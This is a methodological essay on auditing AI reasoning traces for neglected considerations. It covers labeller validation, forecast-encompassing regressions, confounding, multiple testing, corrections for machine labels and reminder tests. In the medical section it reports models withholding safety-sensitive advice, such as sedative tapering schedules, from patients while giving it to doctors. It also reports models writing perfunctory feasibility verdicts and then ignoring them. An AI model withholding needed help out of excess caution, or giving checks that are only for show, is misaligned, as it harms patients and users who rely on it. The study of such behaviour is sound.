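These tools make it easy to get 10,000 answers, but the office still has to check whether they are right. Transluce warns that AI judges interpret instructions literally and inconsistently, often focusing on a phrase in a way its writer didn't intend.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, show how to validate a scanner. They wanted to know whether refusals explained models' poor results on hacking challenges. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so they had a model sort whole transcripts into four categories. On 400 samples that a researcher had labelled, the model reached an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the right category 99% of the time.

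Detecting omissions will probably be less accurate than detecting refusals, because a refusal usually leaves clear evidence in the text or in abandoned work. The figures from *MoReBench* are a more realistic guide. Two experts who judged whether responses met the criteria had an agreement of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The best AI labeller had an F1 score of 77.5% on the group of responses it handled worst. In medicine, Wu and colleagues reported an agreement of 0.804 between their labeller and physicians, compared with 0.784 among physicians.

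Dubois and colleagues say the people who check a scanner should not know its answers or what result the researcher hopes for. They also recommend making the scanner cite the relevant passage, which reduces false claims that something is present. But when the scanner finds nothing, it has no passage to cite, so people must also read a sample of the transcripts it left unmarked. This check is more important for the planning office, whose evidence of neglect is the 1,500 unmarked traces.

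The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) had three models review each transcript for cheating and averaged their confidence. The models' instructions included an "other" category for unlisted kinds of cheating. The office could use a similar category to collect risks missing from its reference list, but it would only find those that at least one trace mentions.

### Omissions in medical advice

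Medicine has the best evidence on how often AI systems leave out something important. Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four specialised clinical tools. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

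The high share of omissions is partly due to the task. A long reference list gives a model many chances to leave something out, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which the model may not have treated as part of the task. The harms were also specialists' estimates, not injuries to real patients. Still, the gaps were not trivial, because an error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

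People can also leave out important considerations, even when the AI's advice includes them. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, the same team found that AI assistance improved treatment plans, but the physicians often left out good recommendations the AI had given them.

Gringras scored harm from omissions separately from harm from wrong statements. Six models averaged between 0.79 and 2.28 for omissions, on a scale from 0 to 4, and between 0.09 and 0.61 for wrong statements, on a scale from 0 to 3. These figures don't measure how often omissions occur in ordinary use, because Gringras chose scenarios in which a model's safety training might conflict with the patient's needs and, apart from a few controls, kept only those that had triggered excessive caution in several models.

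The models often seem to have left out recommendations they were able to make. Gringras presented the same cases as questions from a patient and as questions from a doctor. For actions likely to conflict with safety training, such as giving a schedule for reducing a sedative, the models covered 68.9% when a patient asked and 82.0% when a doctor did. For other actions, the rates were almost the same, at 71.2% and 72.9%. The two versions also differed in wording and some clinical details, so the asker's identity may not explain the whole difference. An auditor who saw only the answers to patients could have mistaken the omissions for an inability to make the recommendations.

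All these studies graded the final advice, not the reasoning. A risk may appear in a model's trace but not in its answer, so the rates can't be applied directly to an audit of traces.

### Omissions compared with other faults in reasoning

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looks for faults in the reasoning itself. Several AI jurors independently read a trace and list its faulty steps, giving each a severity and a supporting quotation. Then either the jurors debate their findings under a moderator that cannot see the trace, or another model merges the lists.

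Pooling helps because a single judge misses many errors. On mathematical solutions in which people had marked the errors, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 62.5% of the faulty steps. Its *balanced F1*, which combines the share of faulty steps caught with the share of sound steps left alone, was 73.7. A jury of three copies of a cheaper open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 82.3. Majority voting worked poorly because jurors rarely flagged the same step. Adding their findings together gave most of the improvement.

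The team then used a jury to profile one model, Nemotron 3 Super, on 1,920 traces from a mathematics competition. The jury flagged 8,711 steps and called 3,681 of them fatal. Incomplete case analysis, where the model doesn't check every possibility, was common, but it was fatal much less often than long reasoning from a false premise that the model never corrected.

This ranking doesn't show that omissions do little harm. It was partly built in, because the published instructions for jurors list "omitting a relevant constraint" as an example of a major error, one level below fatal. Jurors are also told to give the same severity to every later step that relies on an error. If the profile used this rule, one false premise could produce twenty fatal steps, while a missing case might count once. The competition's answers are also single whole numbers, which a model can get right without checking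 every case, whereas a forecast about a building can be wrong because the model overlooked the one thing that will delay it. Wang and colleagues caution that nobody has validated the categories or the jury's explanations.

The ReasoningLens software combines traces into a profile of a model's recurring faults, but uneven detection can distort that profile. Zhang and colleagues tested it with five models as the detector. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found 88% of the planted cases of overthinking but only 48% of the logical errors. If a model made both faults equally often, the profile would show about 1.7 times as much overthinking as faulty logic, after allowing for false alarms at the rates in the test. The team did not report whether the finished profiles were accurate, and neglected considerations would not appear in them at all.

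### Ways the measurement can mislead

A list written with hindsight can make any failure look like neglect, as with the search terms chosen after the financial crisis. If the planners have just read about a school that opened late because of a permit, they will put permits on the list and may forget less obvious risks. Gringras reduced this danger by fixing six to eight critical actions for each scenario while writing it, before grading any responses. The office should likewise date and freeze its list before anyone looks at the failures. It should also report the gap for every item, including those where the model did as well as the planners, because the largest gap on a long list may come from chance or an awkwardly worded question.

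The labeller may share the blind spot it is supposed to find. Gringras had two AI judges score the same responses. Claude Opus 4.6 used a checklist of critical actions and found some harm from omission in 551 of them. Gemini 3 Flash used a simpler scoring guide and gave 477 of those 551 (86.6%) a score of zero.

Having people check the judge didn't expose the problem. Two physicians scored 100 responses using the same guide as Gemini, and they agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras traces the fault to the guide, under which a refusal that refers the patient to usable help can score no worse than 1 out of 4. High agreement can therefore result from everyone using the same flawed guide. The choice of judge also affected the scores. With identical instructions, judges from Google gave the lowest scores for omissions and those from Anthropic gave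 the highest.

The planning office can test its labeller by taking 100 traces that mention the permit, deleting the passages about it and checking whether the labels change. It can also add such a passage to traces that lack one. These tests would show whether the labeller marks the permit as covered just because a trace sounds careful. They would not reveal a risk missing from the list, so some planners should read traces without the list and note anything they expected to see but didn't.

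Empty mentions cause the opposite error, making a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a new version of the office's model begins every trace by copying the file's table of contents, including "permit application: pending". The share of traces that mention the permit application would rise from 40% to 100% and the gap would seem to disappear, even though the forecasts might be no better. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) raises this objection to *MoReBench* and similar tests, which may reward a model for listing considerations it never uses and penalise one that uses them without stating them.

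Longer traces are also more likely to mention each item. *MoReBench* corrects for this with a second score, which multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length in characters. A model that scores 60 with 2,000 characters then gets 30, while one that scores 40 with 1,000 characters stays at 40. This discourages padding, but it can also favour a model that covers less. The office would do better to leave the coverage rate unadjusted, report the length beside it, and count only the traces that raise or weigh the permit.

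## Testing whether neglect predicts failure

The planning office has found a coverage gap of 50 percentage points for permits. To call permits a blind spot, the office also needs evidence that answers are wrong more often when the trace neglects permits. Economists have a similar problem with forecast narratives, and two of their standard tests are a good place to start.

### Two tests from economics

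The *Mincer-Zarnowitz regression*, which dates from 1969, uses only forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = α + β × forecast + noise

If the forecasts make good use of what the forecaster knew, α is 0 and β is 1. Subtracting the forecast from both sides gives an equivalent version:

error = α + (β − 1) × forecast + noise

For good forecasts, both terms before the noise are zero, so the error is unrelated to the forecast. Suppose growth is usually one percentage point lower than forecast when the forecast is 4%, but not when it is 1%. Anyone could then improve the forecasts by lowering the high ones, without knowing anything else about the economy.

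The *encompassing test* adds a measure of the text:

error = α + β × forecast + γ × text measure + noise

Here β should be 0 for a good forecast, because the left side is now the error. If γ is also 0, the text adds nothing to the forecast, and economists say the forecast encompasses the text. A text measure can be much less accurate than the forecast and still have a nonzero γ if it contains information missing from the forecast.

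Clements and Reade (2020), in *Forecasting and forecast narratives*, applied both tests to the Bank of England's inflation reports from 1997 to 2018. They scored common words as positive or negative, doubling the score after a word like "really" and halving it after one like "slightly". The method made some odd mistakes, such as counting "elevated" as good news in "unemployment remains elevated". They then used the relation between tone and the economy over the previous ten quarters to convert each report's tone into a rough forecast of growth or inflation.

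The Bank's growth forecasts failed the Mincer-Zarnowitz test at all eight horizons, from the current quarter to seven quarters ahead. Its inflation forecasts passed for the current quarter but failed clearly from three quarters ahead onwards. At the longest horizon, a higher inflation forecast did not tend to precede higher inflation. One likely reason is that the forecasts moved back towards the official target whatever inflation was at the time.

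These are some of the values of γ from the encompassing test, with standard errors in brackets. Researchers usually treat an estimate as different from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| Horizon | Growth errors | Inflation errors |
|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.169 (0.041) | −0.017 (0.024) |
| Next quarter | 0.186 (0.089) | −0.063 (0.085) |
| Two quarters ahead | 0.119 (0.182) | −0.043 (0.161) |
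| Seven quarters ahead | −0.095 (0.103) | −0.336 (0.250) |

Tone predicted the Bank's growth forecast errors at the two shortest horizons but did not predict its inflation forecast errors at any horizon. For each additional percentage point of growth implied by a report's tone, growth in the current quarter tended to exceed the Bank's forecast by an extra 0.17 points. Tone and the forecast together explained 23.5% of the variation in those errors, while the forecast alone explained 3% in a slightly longer sample.

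Clements and Reade point out that they estimated and judged these relations on the same data, and that testing eight horizons makes a false positive more likely. The next-quarter result is the less secure of the two, because it no longer passes the usual 5% threshold when revised growth figures replace the first official estimates. Changes in tone also failed to predict how the Bank would later revise its forecasts, so the reports offer little evidence that words give early warning. The Greenbook's tone, by comparison, predicted growth errors up to four quarters ahead.

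### Stated confidence as the forecast

For a reasoning trace, the model's stated confidence can replace the forecast. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the error is the outcome minus the confidence. A model that is 80% confident and wrong has an error of −0.8. The text measure equals 1 if the trace neglects the permit, that is, neither raises nor weighs it.

In the invented example, the model considers the permit in 1,000 of the 2,500 relevant traces and gets 700 of those answers (70%) right. It neglects the permit in the other 1,500 and gets 750 (50%) right. If its average confidence is 75% in both groups, it is overconfident by 5 percentage points when it considers the permit and by 25 when it doesn't. The neglect label then adds information that the confidence scores don't contain, and γ is about −20 points.

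The model might instead state an average confidence of 55% when it neglects the permit. It would then be overconfident by 5 points in both groups, and γ would be about zero. A planner deciding which answers to check could rely on the stated confidence and ignore the label. But half of the answers that neglect the permit would still be wrong, and some of them might have been right if the model had considered the permit. The office should therefore report both γ and the plain difference in failure rates.

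### Confounding by difficulty

Answers fail 30% of the time when the model considers the permit and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Project difficulty could explain some or all of this gap, because a complicated project can make failure more likely and also leave the model less room to discuss permits. Economists call such a common cause a *confounder*. To check for this one, the planners sort the 500 projects into 300 easy ones and 200 hard ones.

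| Invented example | Considers the permit | Neglects the permit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy projects | 200 of 800 fail (25%) | 250 of 700 fail (35.7%) | 10.7 points |
| Hard projects | 100 of 200 fail (50%) | 500 of 800 fail (62.5%) | 12.5 points |
| All | 300 of 1,000 fail (30%) | 750 of 1,500 fail (50%) | 20 points |

The overall gap is larger than the gap in either group because the two columns contain different mixes of projects. Of the traces that consider the permit, 80% are about easy projects, compared with 47% of those that neglect it. The traces that neglect the permit would therefore have a higher failure rate even if neglecting it made no difference.

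To remove this effect, the office gives both columns the same mix. Easy projects account for 60% of all relevant traces and hard ones for 40%, so the adjusted failure rates are:

- considers the permit: 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 50% = 35%
- neglects the permit: 0.6 × 35.7% + 0.4 × 62.5% = 46.4%

The gap falls to about 11.4 points, so the mix of projects accounted for over 40% of the original difference.

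A regression of failure on neglect and difficulty would give 11.25 points instead, because it gives more weight to groups in which both kinds of trace are common. This hardly matters here, but it can when the gap varies a lot between groups. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) estimated a pay premium for remote work of about 15% for remote jobs and 23% for jobs that were not remote. An ordinary regression mixes the two, with more weight on the estimate for the smaller group. The planning office probably cares most about the traces that neglected the permit, for which the average gap is 11.7 points. If neglect caused all of that gap, considering the permit would have prevented about 175 of the 750 failures.

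The planners should judge difficulty from the files alone, before seeing any outcomes or traces. If they called a project hard because the model often failed on it, a project could be "hard" only because the model kept neglecting its permit. Adjusting for difficulty would then remove part of the effect the office wants to measure. Sorting projects into two groups is crude even when done carefully, because some hard projects are much harder than others.

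### Comparing traces on the same project

A *within-problem comparison* holds difficulty fixed more completely, because it compares traces about the same project. Suppose the model considers the permit in two of a project's five traces and gets both right, but gets two of the other three wrong. The gap for that project is 67 points. The office averages these gaps over all the projects that have both kinds of trace. The equivalent regression gives every project its own constant:

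failure = project's constant + γ × neglect + noise

The constant absorbs everything that is the same across a project's traces, including features the planners never thought to record.

The method needs projects on which the model sometimes considers the permit and sometimes doesn't. If it considered the permit in all five traces on 200 projects and in none on the other 300, no project would have both kinds of trace to compare. Projects with both kinds must stay in the average even if all five answers are right or all five are wrong. Their gap is zero, and leaving them out would make neglect look more harmful than it is.

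The office also has to include projects that finished on time. Thinking about a missing permit tends to push the model towards predicting "late", which improves its forecasts for late projects and worsens them for punctual ones. An auditor who looked only at late projects, where "on time" is the only wrong answer, could conclude that almost any pessimistic thought improves the forecasts. Showing the gap separately for late and punctual projects would reveal whether considering permits helps the model tell the two apart or only makes it more pessimistic.

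Mixed results are easier to find on problems of middling difficulty. *The Tell-Tale Trace* based its main comparisons on levels at which a model answered between 30% and 90% of the logic problems correctly. It also contains a rare direct test of coverage, using 105 pairs of traces in which Llama3-8B got a formula wrong and Qwen3-14B got the same formula right. There was no clear difference in how much of the formula the two models' traces mentioned (p = 0.206), but the models organised their checking differently. The comparison was between two models with different habits, and the prompt contained every part of the formula, so the result may not apply to a fact that a model has to think of for itself. Still, it shows why an auditor can't assume that failures come from leaving things out.

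Traces on the same project can also differ in other ways. A trace that ends early might omit the permit and also contain a careless scheduling error, and that error might make the answer wrong. The office can check whether the gap remains among traces of similar length, but only an experiment can show that neglecting the permit causes failures.

### Counting projects instead of traces

The 2,500 traces cover only 500 projects, and five attempts at one project tend to succeed or fail together. If *m* is the number of traces per project and ρ is the correlation between the failures of two traces on the same project, the number of independent traces that would carry the same information is:

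traces ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With five traces per project and a within-project correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 2,500 ÷ 3, or about 833. More traces per project would help only a little, because even thousands from each of the 500 projects would provide no more information than 1,000 independent traces.

If the office wrongly treated all 2,500 traces as independent, it would report the adjusted gap of 11.4 points with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 16 points. With an effective sample of 833, the interval is about 4 to 19 points. This wider interval assumes the worst case, in which the model treats the permit the same way in all five traces on a project. If its treatment varies within projects, the interval is narrower. Standard software can calculate the right width if the office specifies which traces belong to which project. The office can also draw whole projects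 at random, with replacement, recalculate the gap, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much the gap varies.

### Testing many considerations

The office's reference list may contain 60 considerations. If none of them affects failure and the office tests each at the usual 5% level, it should expect three false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. An auditor who reports only the most striking result can almost always find a blind spot, even when none exists.

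The *Benjamini-Hochberg correction* limits the share of false alarms among the findings an auditor reports. Each test produces a *p-value*, the chance of a gap at least that large if the consideration made no difference. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit equal to its rank, divided by the number of tests, times 5%. These are the five smallest p-values in an invented set of 60:

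| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.0042 |

The auditor finds the last p-value in the list that is below its limit, here the fourth, and keeps that finding and all those listed above it, including the third, which missed its own limit. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the findings kept will be false alarms.

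Applying the correction to Clements and Reade's eight growth tests supports their caution, because only one of the two findings remains significant. The estimate for the current quarter is over four times its standard error and passes easily. The estimate for the next quarter fails because its p-value is about 4%, above its limit of 1.25%.

The number of tests has to include everything the office tried. If it tested each consideration with two definitions of failure and reported whichever gave the larger gap, it ran 120 tests.

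### Held-back projects and new models

The correction doesn't account for choices the office made after looking at the data, such as rewording the question about permits because the first version showed no gap. The office can address this by using the projects it set aside at the start, provided nobody has read them. On those projects, it tests only the few considerations that survived, with the same wording, labeller and standard of failure as before.

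The 100 or so held-back projects with a pending permit may be too few to detect the gap. In the worst case, the margin of error on the adjusted gap would be about 16 points either way, so a true gap of 11.4 points would often look like no gap. With half of the projects held back, the margin would be about 10 points. *The Tell-Tale Trace* split its problems in half, set its warning thresholds on one half and tested them on the other. The planning office could also wait for more projects to finish, to see whether the pattern holds on new work.

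If the list and the labels are final and the office wants to build a tool that predicts failures, it can use *cross-validation* instead. The office divides the projects into five parts, fits the tool on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until it has tested on every part. Lee and colleagues did this for their step patterns and kept all traces on the same problem in one part.

Like word lists and step patterns, a result about neglect may not carry over to a new model version. When the office updates its model, it should generate new traces on the same projects and remeasure the coverage gap and the difference in failure rates. It should keep the old labeller for this comparison, because otherwise it can't tell whether a change came from the forecasting model or the labeller.

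### How machine-made labels distort a regression

The failure rates so far rely on an AI labeller to mark which traces consider the permit. With the error rates assumed earlier, it misses 10% of the traces that do and wrongly marks 5% of those that don't. If these mistakes are unrelated to whether the answer is right, they shrink the measured gap in failure rates, as a grader's random mistakes do. A measured gap of 20 points would then mean a true gap of about 23.

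Mistakes that are related to the outcome are harder to predict. Farahat's study used 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements that a language model had labelled as remote or not. When the model labelled a job remote, it was nearly always right, so the usual check of reading the flagged texts would have found few errors. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to catch short advertisements that said "remote" at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long ones were for better-paid jobs. A regression on these labels estimated the pay premium for remote work at about 9%, but the corrected figure was about 15%.

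More data would not have helped, because the labeller would have kept making the same mistakes. In 200 resamples, the uncorrected 95% confidence interval never contained the corrected figure.

The planning office's labeller could fail in the same way if careful traces tend to mention the permit only once, in the middle of a long schedule. If those traces also tend to be right, the labeller would wrongly put successes in the "neglects" group, making neglect look less harmful than it is.

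Such mistakes can also create a relation that doesn't exist. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) used a program that detects toxic comments with 92% accuracy. It wrongly labeled comments as toxic more often when the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. With the program's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, but with human labels this relation disappeared. High accuracy therefore does little to prevent such errors. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

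The choice of labeller and prompt can reverse a result. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts each, then related the labels to share prices. Some combinations gave estimates with opposite signs. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, collected 13 million labels from 18 models and checked 2,361 hypotheses against human labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, usually by missing a real effect. Newer models probably make fewer labelling mistakes, but wrong conclusions were most common for results near the threshold of significance, and better prompts made little difference.

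### Repairing the labels with a small human sample

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the traces and use the differences to correct the rest. *Prediction-powered inference* (from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*) and *design-based supervised learning* (from Egami and colleagues) both build on this idea. In its simplest form, each trace gets a corrected value:

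corrected value = machine label + (human label − machine label) ÷ chance of selection

The second part applies only to traces that a person has read. If people read one trace in ten, each mistake they find stands for about ten in the whole corpus. A trace that the machine marked 1 and a person marked 0 gets the value 1 − 10 = −9. This value is meaningless for a single trace, but the average over all traces is still correct.

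Design-based supervised learning trains a model to predict the human label from the machine label and other known facts, then uses that prediction in place of the machine label. Egami and colleagues designed it for cases where the outcome comes from the text, but in the planning office's regression, the explanatory variable comes from the text. The office can avoid this problem by correcting the number of traces in each group, as Farahat did in a more elaborate form, and then calculating the failure rates.

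Suppose planners read 250 of the 2,500 relevant traces. Among the failures they read, the labeller wrongly marked three as considering the permit and missed one that did. Among the successes, it wrongly marked four and missed nine.

| Invented example | Labeller's count | Correction | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglects the permit, fails | 750 | +20 | 770 |
| Neglects the permit, succeeds | 750 | −50 | 700 |
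| Considers the permit, fails | 300 | −20 | 280 |
| Considers the permit, succeeds | 700 | +50 | 750 |

The corrected failure rates are 52.4% and 27.2%, so the gap grows from 20 points to about 25. The earlier correction for random mistakes gave only 23 because it assumed that the labeller was equally likely to miss a mention in a failure and in a success. The office would then repeat the calculation separately for easy and hard projects, since the adjusted gap of 11.4 points also comes from uncorrected labels. Because the correction is based on only 17 mistakes, the corrected gap is uncertain by several points, and the confidence interval has to include that uncertainty.

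A few hundred human labels are often enough. Ludwig and colleagues tested the approach on bills from the US Congress whose subjects trained people had already recorded. They regressed the machine's labels on facts about each bill, such as the sponsor's party. They then regressed the machine's mistakes on the same facts in a small human-labelled sample, and subtracted this result from the first. With 250 human labels for 5,000 bills, this removed nearly all the bias, and 125 labels gave similar results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends having experts label 5% to 10% of the texts, using the same instructions as the model.

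The people who read the sample should not know which answers failed. Farahat compared readings made with and without the salary in view, and seeing the salary seemed to influence the reader's label, though the evidence was not conclusive.

The labeller can also give a probability, such as "70% likely that this trace considers the permit", instead of a yes or no. Wang and Li (2026) compared the two kinds of label in *Beyond Hard Labels*, using three recent models on three sets of texts. Probabilities reduced the error of the final estimates by 3% to 21% with the simple correction above, and by at most 4% with design-based supervised learning.

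These corrections limit false alarms but can make real effects harder to detect. *Prediction-Powered Inference* proves that its confidence intervals are valid however bad the labeller is, and *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed in simulations that the method keeps false alarms at the intended rate, while an earlier method did not. But the corrected intervals are usually wider than uncorrected ones. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections brought false alarms down to the intended level but could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. If the office finds no clear gap after correcting its labels, neglecting permits may still do harm.

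*When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) tries to do without human labels by having the model produce several measures from separate parts of the data and using them to correct one another. This works only if the measures make unrelated mistakes. Ludwig and colleagues doubt that labels from different prompts or models meet this condition, since the models learned from overlapping texts. A labeller that doesn't recognise "once the paperwork is done" as a reference to permits will probably miss it every time. The planning office can read its own traces, so it has little reason to take that risk.

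### What a convincing result reports

| What to report | Problem it addresses | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates in the relevant cases, with and without the consideration | A pattern seen only in failures | 30% and 50% |
| The gap after adjusting for difficulty | Hard cases that cause both neglect and failure | 11.4 points |
| The within-problem gap, and how many problems it uses | Differences between cases that nobody recorded | Separate gaps for late and punctual projects |
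| The result of the encompassing test | Neglect that the stated confidence already reflects | γ of about −20 points if confidence is 75% in both groups |
| A confidence interval based on problems, not traces | Repeated traces counted as new evidence | At worst, about 4 to 19 points |
| The number of considerations tested, and the correction used | False alarms from a long list | 60 considerations, Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% |
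| The gap on held-back problems | Choices made after seeing the data | 100 projects, probably too few |
| The labeller's mistakes among both failures and successes | Biased machine-made labels | 250 traces read by planners who don't know the outcomes |
| The model versions tested | Patterns that disappear after an update | The current model and its successor |

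## Testing whether neglect causes failure, and acting on the result

The planning office can change only one sentence of its model's prompt and run the same projects again. Because the projects are the same, differences in their difficulty can't explain a change in the failure rate. Nobody can rerun the Federal Reserve's 2005 meetings in a similar way, with an extra person asking who would bear the losses on mortgage securities.

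### The reminder test

A *reminder test* adds a neglected consideration to the prompt and measures the change in the number of failures. The office's reminder might read, "Consider whether any permit that is still pending could delay the opening." Adding any sentence could make the model more careful, regardless of the sentence's content, so the office also needs a control prompt with an irrelevant sentence of equal length in the same place, such as "Consider whether any artwork that is still undecided could brighten the lobby."

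The office generates ten new traces for each of the 500 projects with a pending permit, randomly assigning five to each prompt. It grades them against the original contract date, as before.

If neglect causes the whole difference in failure rates within each difficulty group, a reminder that always works would lower the failure rate from 35.7% to 25% among the 700 traces that neglect the permit on easy projects, preventing 75 failures. Among the 800 on hard projects, it would lower the rate from 62.5% to 50%, preventing 100. Failures in the relevant cases would drop from 1,050 to 875, or from 42% to 35%.

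| Failures with the reminder | Failures with the control | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 42% | Neglect caused about all of the adjusted gap |
| 41% | 42% | Neglect caused little of it, or the reminder rarely worked |
| 35% | 35% | The extra sentence helped, whatever it was about |

To interpret the 41%, the office must check how often the new traces consider the permit. If that share rose only from 40% to 50%, the reminder worked in just a sixth of the traces that needed it, so the rate would fall by only about one point even if neglecting the permit caused the whole gap. If the share rose to 95%, something else probably explains most of the gap. A one-point difference could also be chance, since the margin of error is about two points even if the reminder helps all projects equally.

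The office should rerun all the relevant projects, because a model that failed by chance will often succeed on a second try without help. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), retrying with a diagnosis of the error fixed 18.5% of 1,068 failures, while a plain retry fixed 15.1%. Without the plain retry for comparison, the diagnosis would have looked more than five times as useful as it was.

### What happened when researchers stated the missing fact

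In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 everyday scenarios with an unstated requirement of this kind and reports what is probably the closest published experiment to a reminder test.

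One version of each scenario added a clause stating the requirement, for example that a couch was too heavy to carry. A control version added an irrelevant clause of similar length in the same position, such as one about the couch's fabric. Compared with the control, stating the requirement raised the share of right answers by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, the three models that missed requirements most often. The other seven models gained at most 7 points. The irrelevant clause had almost no effect, so the gains came from the content of the clause stating the requirement. That clause supplied a fact, though, which is stronger help than a suggestion to think about permits.

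Li and colleagues also changed one detail so that the requirement no longer applied, such as replacing the couch with a lamp. The ten models still acted as if the requirement applied in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. The team therefore scored each model by its *selectivity*, the share of cautious choices when the requirement applied minus the share when it didn't. They also gave four models three general instructions, such as to list the conditions that must hold. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly improved selectivity, by 4 points. Listing conditions didn't help GPT-5.4 when a requirement applied, and it made the model act on absent requirements 5 points more often.

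A reminder about permits could likewise make the model predict "late" whenever a permit is pending. To check this, the office can take the share of late projects that the model forecast as "late" and subtract the share of punctual projects that it forecast as "late". If the reminder raises both shares equally, it has only made the model more pessimistic.

An AI grader must not be told which consideration is being tested. Li and colleagues gave one grader the requirement behind each scenario, and it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions where that requirement didn't apply.

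### When the model names the permit without using it

Suppose every new trace mentions the permit, but failures stay at 42%. Permits may not have caused the failures, or the model may already have accounted for them without mentioning them. The model may also have repeated the reminder and then produced the same schedule as before, in which case the test has not shown what would happen if it took the permit into account.

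Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found this pattern with 1,145 requests that cannot work as described, such as carrying sand in an open funnel. The requests contain prices, distances and times that invite a calculation. The researchers added one of three warnings to the prompt and tested two models:

| | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Never raises the problem, no warning | 27.1% | 43.0% |
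| Never raises the problem, with a warning | 0.2–5.1% | 1.2–12.2% |
| Recognises it and declines, no warning | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Recognises it and declines, with a warning | 43.8–57.4% | 32.1–42.5% |

The warnings nearly eliminated silence, but the models still mishandled about half of the requests or more. The instruction to start with a verdict on feasibility prevented silence most often but changed the outcome least. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes wrote a perfunctory verdict and then ignored it. Every request in the benchmark was impossible, so the results don't measure how often the warnings would make a model refuse a sensible request.

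The office should therefore sort the new traces by whether they only name the permit, raise it or weigh it. If most only name it, a more demanding reminder may work better, such as "Estimate the opening date if the permit arrives two months late." If most weigh it properly and failures still don't fall, neglecting the permit probably isn't causing them.

The reasoning also has to come before the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a reply to the car wash question in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended walking before correctly working out that the car had to be at the car wash.

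### Resampling from a chosen sentence

A reminder test can't show which sentence in a trace changed the answer. To find that sentence, the office can use *resampling*, in which the model continues a finished trace many times from a chosen point.

Suppose a trace contains the sentence "The permit is still pending, so the start may slip." The office generates 100 continuations from just after this sentence, and 40 conclude "on time". It then generates another 100 from just before the sentence and discards any whose first sentence makes the same point in other words. If 65% of the rest conclude "on time", the sentence lowered the chance of that answer by 25 percentage points.

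*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 20 traces on ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan or turned back from an earlier idea affected the answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. Calculations probably matter less because a model that has a plan will usually do them anyway. A note about a pending permit in a building forecast is most like a recalled fact, but the ranking may not hold for these forecasts because mathematics problems state the facts that matter.

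Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that an idea removed from a trace often returns later, so they resampled until it stayed out before measuring the effect. They also found that inserting handwritten sentences had small and unstable effects on decisions, while sentences the model had produced at that point had larger ones. To learn what effect considering the permit would have, the office should generate many continuations and keep those that raise it, instead of inserting a sentence of its own. If the model never raises the permit on a project, the office has to rely on the reminder test.

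Traces in the mathematics study averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in one trace would take about 14,400 continuations. Macar and colleagues used a design that needed fewer continuations to study how Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. They collected 500 traces for each version of eight résumés, continued each trace only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. Calling an applicant overqualified, for example, made rejection more likely. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

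The office could average over all sentences about permits in the same way. The main limit is still the amount of computing required. The office also needs a model that can continue a partial trace, which usually means an open-weight one.

### Whether another attempt would succeed

Rerunning can also show what kind of failure occurred. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) continued failed traces from many points and sorted them into three types. In a *capability gap*, attempts almost never succeeded, even from the start. In a *near miss*, the model could still have succeeded late in the trace. In the third type, success was possible until one step made it very unlikely. The team counted a success rate of 10% or less as unrecoverable.

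On hard mathematics problems, capability gaps were the most common type of failure for both Qwen3 models in the study, and fewer than half of the failed traces were recoverable. But a capability gap shows only that the model doesn't succeed on its own. If the permit never comes up in the office model's reasoning about a certain project, all its attempts may fail, even though adding one sentence to the prompt would fix them.

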